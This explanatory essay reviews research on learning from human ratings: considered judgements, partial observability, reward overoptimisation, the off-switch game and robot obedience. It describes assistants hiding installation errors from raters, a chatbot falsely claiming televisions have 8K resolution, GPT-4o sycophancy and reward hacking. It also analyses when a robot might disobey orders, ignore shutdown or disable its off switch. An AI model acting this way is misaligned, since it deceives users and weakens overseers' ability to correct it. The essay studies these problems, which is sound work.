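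Volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true. Some statements, such as the claim that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, required a rough estimate. For these, people had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then up to three minutes more. Other statements came from American politicians, and people had longer to judge them and could search the web. The researchers collected more than 25,000 judgements.

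Slow judgements were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People who were confident at first tended to stay with their answer, while many others started near 50% and became more confident in one direction or the other.

The researchers then hid most of the slow judgements from their algorithms. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave. On the estimation questions, always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138. One of the best methods had an error of 0.098 when it could learn from all the slow judgements in the training data, and 0.114 when it had only about 3% of them, so it kept about 60% of its advantage over always predicting 50%.

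This is encouraging for developers who can collect only a few careful ratings. But Evans and colleagues warn that their dataset has serious faults, including that the fast and slow judgements were too similar. When people rarely change their minds, their fast judgements are bound to predict their slow ones fairly well. The harder cases are those like the bean recipe, where a person's quick opinion is the opposite of their careful one.

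Predicting a considered judgement is different from finding the truth. One comparison model always predicted that people would give the correct answer with complete confidence. Its error on the estimation questions was 0.216, much worse than always predicting 50%, because people were often still unsure or wrong after four minutes. A system that predicted considered judgements perfectly would reproduce those remaining doubts and mistakes.

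People seem to gain from a second look. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that human annotators' scores improved on a second pass by an average of 17.8% on a subjective task about film ratings, and by 6.0% and 4.7% on two tasks with objective answers. Language models did not show the same benefit, and on the film task every model did worse on its second attempt, by between 5.1% and 29.2%. Developers therefore can't assume that asking a language model to think again will show what raters would say after reflection.

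These scores need a reference answer, so they can't show whether a second look improves judgements that don't have one. For example, someone who rereads two letters of condolence may change which one they prefer without having corrected a mistake.

### When raters see only part of what a system did

More time also helps little when the rater can't see the evidence. When a chatbot searches the web or runs software, much of the work is hidden from the user who rates the result. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what a system learns from such ratings in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the rater forms a belief about what happened and then judges according to that belief, with the usual Boltzmann noise.

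In one of their examples, an assistant that installs software can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log, which is all the rater sees.

Suppose installation succeeds half the time and a success is worth 5. A failure is worth −4 if the error message is visible and −5 if it is hidden, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. When the log contains no message about the program, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. Such a log therefore seems to be worth 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

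| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it appears to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any error | 0 | 2 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors, because hiding them looks best to raters even though showing them is best. This would happen with any rater who put the chance of a hidden failure below 80%. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the system scores higher by making raters overestimate its results more than the best available behaviour would. The definition concerns only the effect on raters' beliefs, so it doesn't require the system to intend to deceive them.

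The opposite fault, *overjustification*, occurs when a system sacrifices too much to prove that it did well. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can print a long, tedious log proving it worked. The success is worth 5 without the long log and 4 with it. If the rater sees no message and thinks there is only a 50% chance that the program was installed, the quiet success seems worth 2.5, so the assistant learns to print the long log every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly meeting to go over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

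A more trusting rater wouldn't solve the problem. If installing a program sometimes fails with an error message, not trying looks better because it never produces one. As the rater's trust increases, the assistant goes from printing long logs to doing nothing, without ever learning to install the program quietly.

Lang and colleagues prove that these two faults cover every case of a certain kind. They assume that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. For any way of behaving,

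apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If training on ratings leads to behaviour that looks better than the truly best behaviour but is actually worse, the left side must be larger for the learned behaviour. Raters must therefore overestimate the learned behaviour more than the best one (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both.

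A learner could try to allow for what raters can't see. In four small tests with simulated raters, a learner that knew exactly what the raters believed found the best behaviour three times, while standard training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings left more than one possible answer. The first installation example has the same problem. The rater treats a silent log as worth −1, which fits a hidden failure worth −5 and not trying worth 0, but fits equally well with a hidden failure worth 3 and not trying worth −2. The ratings depend only on the average, so some reward functions that fit them would still encourage the assistant to hide errors.

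Real raters' beliefs also differ from person to person, and nobody knows them exactly. A more practical option, which Lang and colleagues mention, is to combine many cheap ratings based on the log with a few expensive ones from people who have inspected everything.

### Ratings after the consequences

Sometimes the missing information is about the future. A shopper who has just talked to a helpful sales assistant can't know whether the television will do what the assistant promised. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training a chatbot on ratings given at this point rewards it for raising expectations, whether or not the product meets them. They propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate, and call this *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*.

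Their main experiment used a simulated shop. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought a product that failed the requirement got −1. A customer who bought a suitable product got the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough got 0.8.

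A language model simulated the customers and supplied all the training feedback. When it rated the chatbot right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated customer learned the outcome before rating, satisfaction and utility both rose.

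The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the finished chatbots. Everyone rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
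| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer looking only at the first row would have concluded that the two chatbots were about equally good. With the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they did.

A simulated outcome can help even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot sends the customer away with a utility of 0. A dishonest one claims a television has 8K and makes a sale that the customer expects to be worth 1 but is worth −1. The lie therefore gets a higher immediate rating than honesty, but a lower rating in accurate hindsight. If the simulation wrongly reports 8K resolution 20% of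 the time, the sale appears to be worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is still below 0. A more persuasive lie would raise the customer's expectations but not the simulated resolution. The simulation still has to be fairly good, though. In this example, the lie would be rated higher than honesty if the simulation were wrong more than half the time.

Hindsight is easy to apply in the shop example because the researchers gave each person a requirement, which made clear what would serve them, and one fact showed whether the purchase had been a mistake. It is harder to apply to the novelist, whose friends may have finished the new chapter because of the cuts, or because they were on holiday and had more time to read. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

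Instead of simulating consequences, a system can wait for them. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, describe a system called BITE that looks for later events that may be related to a user's conversation with a chatbot, then asks the user to evaluate the conversation again. They caution that the event is only a prompt for reflection and doesn't establish that the user acted on the advice or that the advice caused what happened.

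### Short-term approval in ChatGPT

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, described earlier, gave too much weight to first judgements in a product with about 500 million weekly users. In its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

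OpenAI's longer account explains how this could happen even though a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and it believes the update weakened the influence of the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. So the thumbs data could be useful evidence and still do harm if training gave them too much weight.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as it should. User feedback therefore contributed both to the mistake and to its discovery. People may have changed their minds about the flattery, or the wider public may have included more people who disliked it from the start. OpenAI's account doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

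OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but not with flattery they go on enjoying. Someone could be satisfied for years with a chatbot that supported every impulsive decision they made, and blame the results on bad luck. OpenAI also noted that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, whose consequences can take a long time to appear. Even then, users can rarely tell what would have happened if they had ignored the advice.

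### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies faced a similar choice before chatbots became popular. Their algorithms often select posts by predicting *engagement*, such as whether someone will reply to a post, share it or linger on it. People can engage with a post and still wish they had not seen it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted.

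In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, among other things, whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much responses typically vary). But they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Those tweets were considerably angrier, and the algorithm's selections as a whole expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so a company that measured what people want by time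 spent would have seen the algorithm only as a success.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed for each person from the ten tweets they said they valued most, out of the roughly twenty collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, though it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

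So people may stand by some of the preferences that critics hope reflection would remove. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side could be partly deliberate, and not only a reflex that algorithms exploit. If so, asking people what they endorse gives better evidence about what they want from a feed, but doesn't ensure that the result is good for anyone else. The evidence is limited, though, because people chose from only twenty tweets, half of them from the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose. People also answered many questions about each tweet in a single survey, which takes more reflection than scrolling but much less than thinking carefully about one's own preferences.

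### People who are still learning what they like

A person's first ratings may differ from later ones because the person has not yet found out what they like. Someone new to a film service might try romances and documentaries before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices alone, when only the person sees how rewarding each choice was.

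They consider two assumptions about how the person learns. The weaker one is that the person has *no regret*, meaning their average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. For example, if their total shortfall after T films is at most √T, the average is at most 0.1 per film after 100 films and 0.01 after 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always recommends the person's last choice will have a total shortfall at most 1 larger than the person's.

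But the observer may never learn how much the person likes anything else. Someone who settles on thrillers would choose them whether they found documentaries nearly as good or unbearable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee recovering the full reward function from a no-regret learner.

The stronger assumption is that the person follows the Boltzmann formula, using their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates converge on the truth:

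total error in the person's estimates after T choices ≤ c × T^α, where α is between 0 and 1

Here c is a constant. Because α is less than 1, the total error grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks. The observer can then recover the rewards by counting choices. If someone chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, the reward for thrillers is higher than for comedies by log(60/30) = 0.69, and the reward for comedies is higher than for documentaries by log(30/10) = 1.10. Early experiments distort these figures at first, but their share of the total shrinks as choices accumulate. As in the earlier models, the observer needs to know β and fix the zero point of the scale.

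This is a helpful model of a newcomer, but it assumes convergence rather than proving it. The assumption has to be added because the Boltzmann formula describes how people choose, not how they learn. It requires that the person's true rewards stay the same and that experience eventually reveals them. Choosing films probably comes close to meeting both requirements, since people find out within two hours whether they enjoyed one. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance feels better immediately, while any harm to their judgement comes later and is hard to trace. Their estimates could converge on how pleasant the answers are, and the observer would learn that instead of their true rewards. The novelist's case fails the first requirement, because her month of rewriting changed what she wanted.

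### The case for an ideal adviser

Some philosophers take considered judgement to its limit and define what is good for a person by what they would want under ideal conditions. Harsanyi's true preferences are one example, and Peter Railton gave another influential version in 1986. Railton imagines an idealised self who knows everything relevant about the person's body, character and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. On his account, what is good for the actual person is what their idealised self would want them to want.

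Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would upset his stomach further. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. If Lonnie rated the two drinks now, he would choose the milk and be mistaken. The main attraction of Railton's theory, and of Harsanyi's, is that a person can be mistaken in this way without anyone imposing an outside standard on him.

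David Enoch questioned this in *Why Idealize?* (2005). It makes sense to read a watch under good conditions because there is a fact about the time that the watch might get wrong. Idealising people's preferences would make sense for the same reason if there were an independent fact about what is good for them. But if their good depends on what they want, it isn't obvious why only informed wants should count. David Sobel replies that information lets people respond to an option as it really is. Lonnie craves a drink that would make him feel better, and the milk on the table would not.

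A developer can use considered judgements without settling this dispute. Anyone who treats ratings as evidence of a person's interest already accepts that the ratings can be wrong about it, so Enoch's watch is a fair comparison. The developer also needs only a better judgement, not a perfect one. But the objections to ideal advisers still matter, because several apply to any system that predicts what people would say after reflection.

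### Does reflection lead to one answer?

Sobel raised a problem for full-information theories in a 1994 paper. To compare two lives properly, an adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, but having lived one could change how the other feels. Someone who has known great luxury, for example, may not be able to appreciate a simple life the way someone who had never left it would. The order in which the adviser samples the lives could therefore affect the verdict. Even if the adviser forgot each life before starting the next, they would have to remember all of them at the end to compare them, and the memories could then interfere with each other.

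Raters face a smaller version of this problem. The novelist may find the praise evasive if she reads the harsh comments first, or the criticism unkind if she reads the praise first. A developer could give different raters the same information in different orders and trust only the conclusions that don't depend on the order. This would leave some pairs of answers unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel's method does. It would still rank the bean recipes, because raters will reject recipe A no matter when they learn about the toxin.

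A more basic worry is that reflection may create a preference where there was none. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often express no real preference, and that developers should distinguish people who have no preference from people who disagree. People without a preference will usually give an answer when asked to think harder, but they may have formed it only while thinking. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that choosing can change what people want. After a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially when their original preference was weak.

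People may even defend a choice they didn't make. In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the alternative and see whether the person notices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies the idea to annotation and reports that annotators did not detect the swapped preferences. If a developer asked them to reflect on "their" choice, some might give thoughtful reasons for the option they had rejected.

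One reply is that a preference can be worth respecting even if reflection created it. The novelist may have had no settled view about slow chapters until she worked out what kind of book she wanted to write. If she reasoned from accurate information and nobody manipulated her, her conclusion is a better guide to helping her than her first click. Kanwal and Tran develop this idea into a proposal for AI systems. They accept that some influence on people's preferences is unavoidable, but propose that AI systems should aim to influence them only through good information, without manipulation, and in ways that people endorse on reflection.

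A chatbot trained on considered ratings can influence its own reward by guiding the user's reflection. Suppose it asks the novelist, "What did you find most encouraging about my comments?" before she gives her final rating. She will probably think of something, and her rating will rise. The simulated outcomes in the shop were useful because they did not depend on what the chatbot said. To protect the second judgement in a similar way, someone other than the chatbot should choose the questions and supply the information.

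### When the actual person disagrees

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information might turn the adviser into a different kind of person, because learning enough facts could change the character we bring to them. It is then unclear why the adviser's opinion should have any authority over the actual person, who may find it alien. Sobel adds that after experiencing the best lives available, the adviser might see an ordinary life much as we might see a life with severe brain damage, and think the actual person would be better off dead.

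Railton's theory partly answers this question. The adviser says what they would want if they were in the actual person's position, not what they want for themselves. A fully informed Lonnie isn't thirsty, but he can still recommend water to the Lonnie who is. This deals with differences in circumstances, but less well with differences in values, because an adviser who has come to despise comfort may recommend a hard life to someone who has always loved comfort.

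Rosati suggested a further condition in 1996. Roughly, the fact that someone would want something under idealised conditions bears on their good only if they would care about that fact when thinking about it in an ordinary good state, such as being awake, calm and free from distraction. Most people would care what they would think of a recipe if they knew about its hazards, but fewer would care what they would think of their novel after living a thousand other lives. A developer could test this condition by asking raters, before showing them any answers, whose knowledge they would want to have when choosing, and whether they would want to hear about health risks, other readers' opinions or the long-term effects of similar advice.

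Rosati's condition favours modest improvements on a first judgement over distant idealisations. Another reason to prefer modest improvements is that they are easier to check. If a system predicts that the novelist would choose B with more information, a developer can give her that information. If she understands it and still chooses A, the prediction was wrong. Someone could still defend the prediction by claiming that she would choose B if she knew even more, but they would have to specify what else she needs to know.

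## What does a system do differently when ratings can be overruled?

Treating a rating as fallible doesn't always change what a system should do. Suppose raters score one letter of condolence 2 and another 1, but each score is as likely to be 5 too high as 5 too low. On average, the letters are still worth 2 and 1. A *risk-neutral* system, which judges options only by their average reward, therefore picks the first letter, just as it would if the scores were exact.

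An agent that is uncertain about its rewards can replace each one with its average and behave identically, as long as it cannot learn more about them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a well-known result. Uncertainty affects behaviour when it shifts the averages, when it makes a question worth asking, or when the system can revise its choice later.

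### A flaw the raters could not see

Suppose answer A is worth 1. Raters' scores imply that answer B is worth 2, but there is a 20% chance that B has a flaw they could not see, which would make it worth −10. A system that takes the scores as the truth picks B. A system that takes them as evidence calculates B's average value:

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−10) = −0.4

It therefore picks A. The system is still risk-neutral, but the possible error is all in one direction, so it lowers B's average. If the chance of a flaw were below one in 12, B would have the higher average and the system would pick it despite the risk.

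The system could also check B before choosing. With a perfect check, it would use B the 80% of the time that B is sound and A otherwise, for an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Without the check, the best average it can get is 1. The difference, 0.8, is the *value of information*, and it is the most the system should give up to make the check.

An imperfect review is worth less than a perfect one. If a reviewer never raises a false alarm and catches 90% of flaws, the review is worth 0.58. If the reviewer catches only half, B is worth just 0.67 on average even after passing the review, so the system should pick A whatever the reviewer reports. The review is then worth nothing because it can't change the decision. Asking 100 more raters who can't see the flaw is worthless for the same reason.

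A system can sometimes find out what it needs to know by acting and letting the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking a question with the value of acting at once, which includes what the assistant would learn from a correction. Suppose a chatbot assigns a 70% probability to a user wanting a formal letter. Answering a question means a loss of 0.1 to the user in time and annoyance, and correcting a wrong draft means a loss of 0.2. Drafting the formal letter at once has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is less than 0.1, so the chatbot should draft. If the user wants a bean recipe, however, the chatbot should first ask whether the beans are tinned, because a correction might arrive only after the user has fallen ill.

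### Why the highest score is usually too high

A system that searches for high scores will tend to find answers whose scores are too high. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The answers' true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The winning score is about 3.5 on average, but the winning answer's true reward averages only about 1.8. This happens because an answer is more likely to win if its error is positive, even though the errors average zero across all 100 answers.

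In this example, the best estimate of an answer's reward is

score × variance of rewards / (variance of rewards + variance of errors)

which halves every score. This corrects the system's expectations but not its choice, since halving every score leaves the order the same. The choice changes if some scores are less reliable than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 3 implies a reward of 0.75, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 implies a reward of 1.6. A system that treats scores as evidence should pick the second answer.

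*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens as a system optimises harder against a learned reward. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

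The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When the system picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(a − bd)

Here a and b are positive constants, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and its starting point. The score peaks when d = a/2b and returns to its starting level when d = a/b. Gao and colleagues found this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it on values up to 60,000. Reward models trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. When they used reinforcement learning instead, a penalty for moving away from the starting point worked much like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

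Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall. With such errors, the winning answer's true reward tends to be lower than its score, but a higher score still implies a higher reward on average. Gao and colleagues infer that the errors must be distributed differently or that something else is going wrong. One possibility is that training first corrects real faults, and once few remain, the easiest way to raise the score further is to add padding that the reward model scores too highly.

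This experiment also leaves out the mistakes a real rater can make, such as missing the bean toxin. The gold model was the standard of what was good, so the researchers measured only how badly the smaller models imitated it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They prove that, in a simplified model,

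gain in reward ≤ s√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where s is the standard deviation of rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, allowing more divergence doesn't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. A hundred times as many comparisons would justify increasing K by only about 4.6. If the data are the limiting factor, doubling the limit on the gain would take trillions of relevant comparisons instead of a thousand.

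Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the pattern fitted the results closely. The same upper limit holds in theory when raters make Bradley–Terry errors, although more noise can reduce a developer's guaranteed gain. But if most raters share a bias, more comparisons would seem to justify more optimisation while the system moved further from what is good for people.

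### Reward models that report their uncertainty

To tell reliable scores from unreliable ones, a developer can train an *ensemble* of several reward models and see how much they disagree. Suppose eight out of ten models give answer B a score of 2 and the other two give it −10. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare three common ways to combine such scores, which are to take the average, to take the lowest, and to take the average minus a multiple of the variance. They show that all three are special cases or approximations of one formula:

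effective reward = −k log(average of exp(−r/k))

Here r is each model's score, and k sets how pessimistic the system should be. With a very large k, the effective reward is the average score, which is −0.4 for B. It falls to −3.5 when k is 5 and −8.4 when k is 1, and approaches the lowest score, −10, as k approaches zero. The variance rule approximates this formula well when the scores are roughly normally distributed, but B's scores aren't, and with k at 1 the rule gives about −13, lower than any of the ten models' scores.

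Treating scores as evidence requires only the average, so anything below −0.4 reflects extra pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version of the formula, which raises the reward of uncertain answers and would give B an effective reward of 1.0 when k is 5. They favour the pessimistic version because training tends to exploit a reward model's errors. That is a good reason, but it depends on how the system will use the scores, and pessimism would be much less justified in a system that chose between two fixed answers.

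Common training methods can make uncertain scores more influential. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A useful answer scored 8, and a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scored 20. The training method weights each answer according to how far its score is above or below the group average, which was 9. It therefore slightly discouraged the useful answer, with a weight of −0.15, and strongly encouraged the long one, with a weight of 1.66.

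Pan and colleagues train a reward model to give a range of plausible scores as well as a single number. They adjust the ranges on held-back data until a chosen share contains the recorded score, then reduce the influence of answers with wide ranges in training. They report less exploitation of the reward model on three datasets. However, their guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the held-back ones, and training a language model gradually reduces that resemblance.

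These methods mostly measure uncertainty caused by too little data. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several of them and finds that the reward model's size and starting point matter most. None of these methods would reveal a mistake that most raters make. Ten reward models trained on the same votes for the dangerous bean recipe will probably all give it similarly high scores. Hahami and colleagues also note earlier findings that members of an ensemble can fail in the same way.

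*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also reduces the reward when human annotators disagree. This catches some doubtful answers, but it penalises answers that suit only some people and misses any mistake that all the annotators share. The system therefore has to estimate the 20% chance of a hidden flaw in answer B from something other than the ratings, such as a record of how often experts found serious mistakes in similar answers.

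### Choosing what to ask

A system that tracks where its evidence is weak can ask the person about those points. One common method picks the question whose answer is expected to provide the most information about the person's rewards. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee, and its owner is equally likely to care a lot about how close it comes to people or not to care at all. If the owner would choose the more distant of two paths 95% of the time if they care and 5% of the time if they don't, their choice provides 0.71 bits of information. If they would choose each path half the time whether or not they care, their choice is just as hard to predict but provides no information.

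*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this method to robots that have already watched a person demonstrate a task. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close they come to another person. A standard learner treats that carelessness as a preference, so it uses its first few questions just to correct that mistake.

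Merker and colleagues first sort the task's features into three groups, using an existing method to identify the features the person taught well. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about relevant features that the person taught badly, and assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, have almost no effect on reward. Questions about the badly taught features are then the most informative.

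In simulations, this gave 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, in one setting after four questions. The robot could also tell the person which feature it was unsure about. In a study with 12 people, both the better starting point and these explanations improved what the robot learned, and the two worked best together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

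But the explanations left one participant unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had mentioned. When people attend only to the distance from a person, their answers don't show how they would trade it off against keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one badly taught feature, robots that gave explanations did well at first and then got worse as they asked more questions. In the 12-person study, the robot was also told which features were badly taught, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot misidentifies them. A chatbot would not ask about toxins if it had never considered them.

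The most informative question isn't always the most useful one. A chatbot might be very unsure whether a user prefers grams or ounces, but if a recipe can list both, the answer won't change what it should do. Unlike counting bits, the value of information takes this into account.

### The off-switch game

So far, the system has used people's judgements to choose an answer, but a person can also tell it to stop. If the system treats this instruction as evidence about what is good for the person, it could conclude that the instruction is a mistake.

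Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this question using a game between a person and a robot, their term for any AI system. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Switching off has a value of 0.

Suppose an assistant tidying a computer is considering deleting a folder. Deleting it is worth 2 if the files are duplicates and −10 if they are the only copies. The user knows which is true. The table shows the average value of each choice for users with different levels of consistency, calculated with the Boltzmann formula.

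| Chance that the files are duplicates | The user's β | Delete at once | Wait for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Never makes mistakes | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

If the user never makes mistakes, waiting is best because the user will stop the assistant only when the files are worth keeping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad. This is the value of information again, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good.

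In the third row, the user makes so many mistakes that the assistant does better by not asking. In the last row, the user is fairly reliable, but the assistant is so confident in the deletion that the user is more likely to block a good one than to prevent a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that shouldn't give a toddler an off switch on the way to preschool.

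When the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, they show that

advantage of waiting = v × S − |m| × C

S is how much more likely the person is, on average, to approve the action for each extra unit of value. C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore worth more when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions respond to how good the action is, and less when the robot has a strong view and expects the person to overrule it.

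*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several models of human error. If the person makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. This uncertainty is not always enough, as the third row of the table shows.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. They also point out that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn about the person in another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself. Its reason to wait would also weaken as it learned more, because the person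 would have less left to tell it.

### Should a robot obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question to repeated orders. A person who knows what they want gives an order at each step but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot can follow the order, or estimate what the person wants from all the orders so far and act on that estimate.

It can be proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, it can do better by sometimes disobeying. Suppose someone has ordered coffee without sugar on 20 mornings and orders it with sugar today. The robot initially considers it equally likely that they prefer unsweetened coffee by 1 or sweetened coffee by 1. If β is 1, the odds that they prefer it unsweetened are now about 180 million to one, so the robot treats today's order as a mistake and leaves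 out the sugar.

The robot may be right, since people do press the wrong button. But the calculation assumes that the person's tastes never change and that nothing else matters to them. They may have started to like sugar, or they may feel faint. Milli and colleagues found that robots with incomplete models of what people care about obeyed less often than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient and still eventually learned to do as well as possible.

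A robot that used the rewards that best explained the person's orders acted the same way whatever β it assumed, because changing a single β only changes the units of the rewards. The theoretically best robot also used a prior, so a wrong β could change how much weight it gave to the orders, and therefore what it did.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys each of the first few orders and checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. A robot that uses the best-fitting rewards should nearly always pass this test if its model is right. If it often fails, its model can't represent what the person wants, so it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

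### A robot that has the wrong model

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot may ignore a shutdown instruction in exactly the cases where the instruction matters most. In CIRL, or *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is. The off-switch game is a simple case of CIRL.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ, but the robot does not. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error, so that the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

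A faulty robot can learn a great deal about θ from the person's instructions, but this doesn't change what it does, because the risky action looks better to it whatever θ is. An instruction to shut down doesn't help either, since shutting down is worth only 0 and the robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the game's average value by 50 × 5% = 2.5. The person can gain at most 2, so the game has a negative value however cleverly they give instructions.

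The earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume that the robot draws the right conclusions about the person's reward. An instruction to stop can correct a robot that doesn't know θ, but not one that uses θ in the wrong formula. Carey adds that a wrong prior could cause the same problem, for example if the robot were certain that people who ask it to stop are usually confused.

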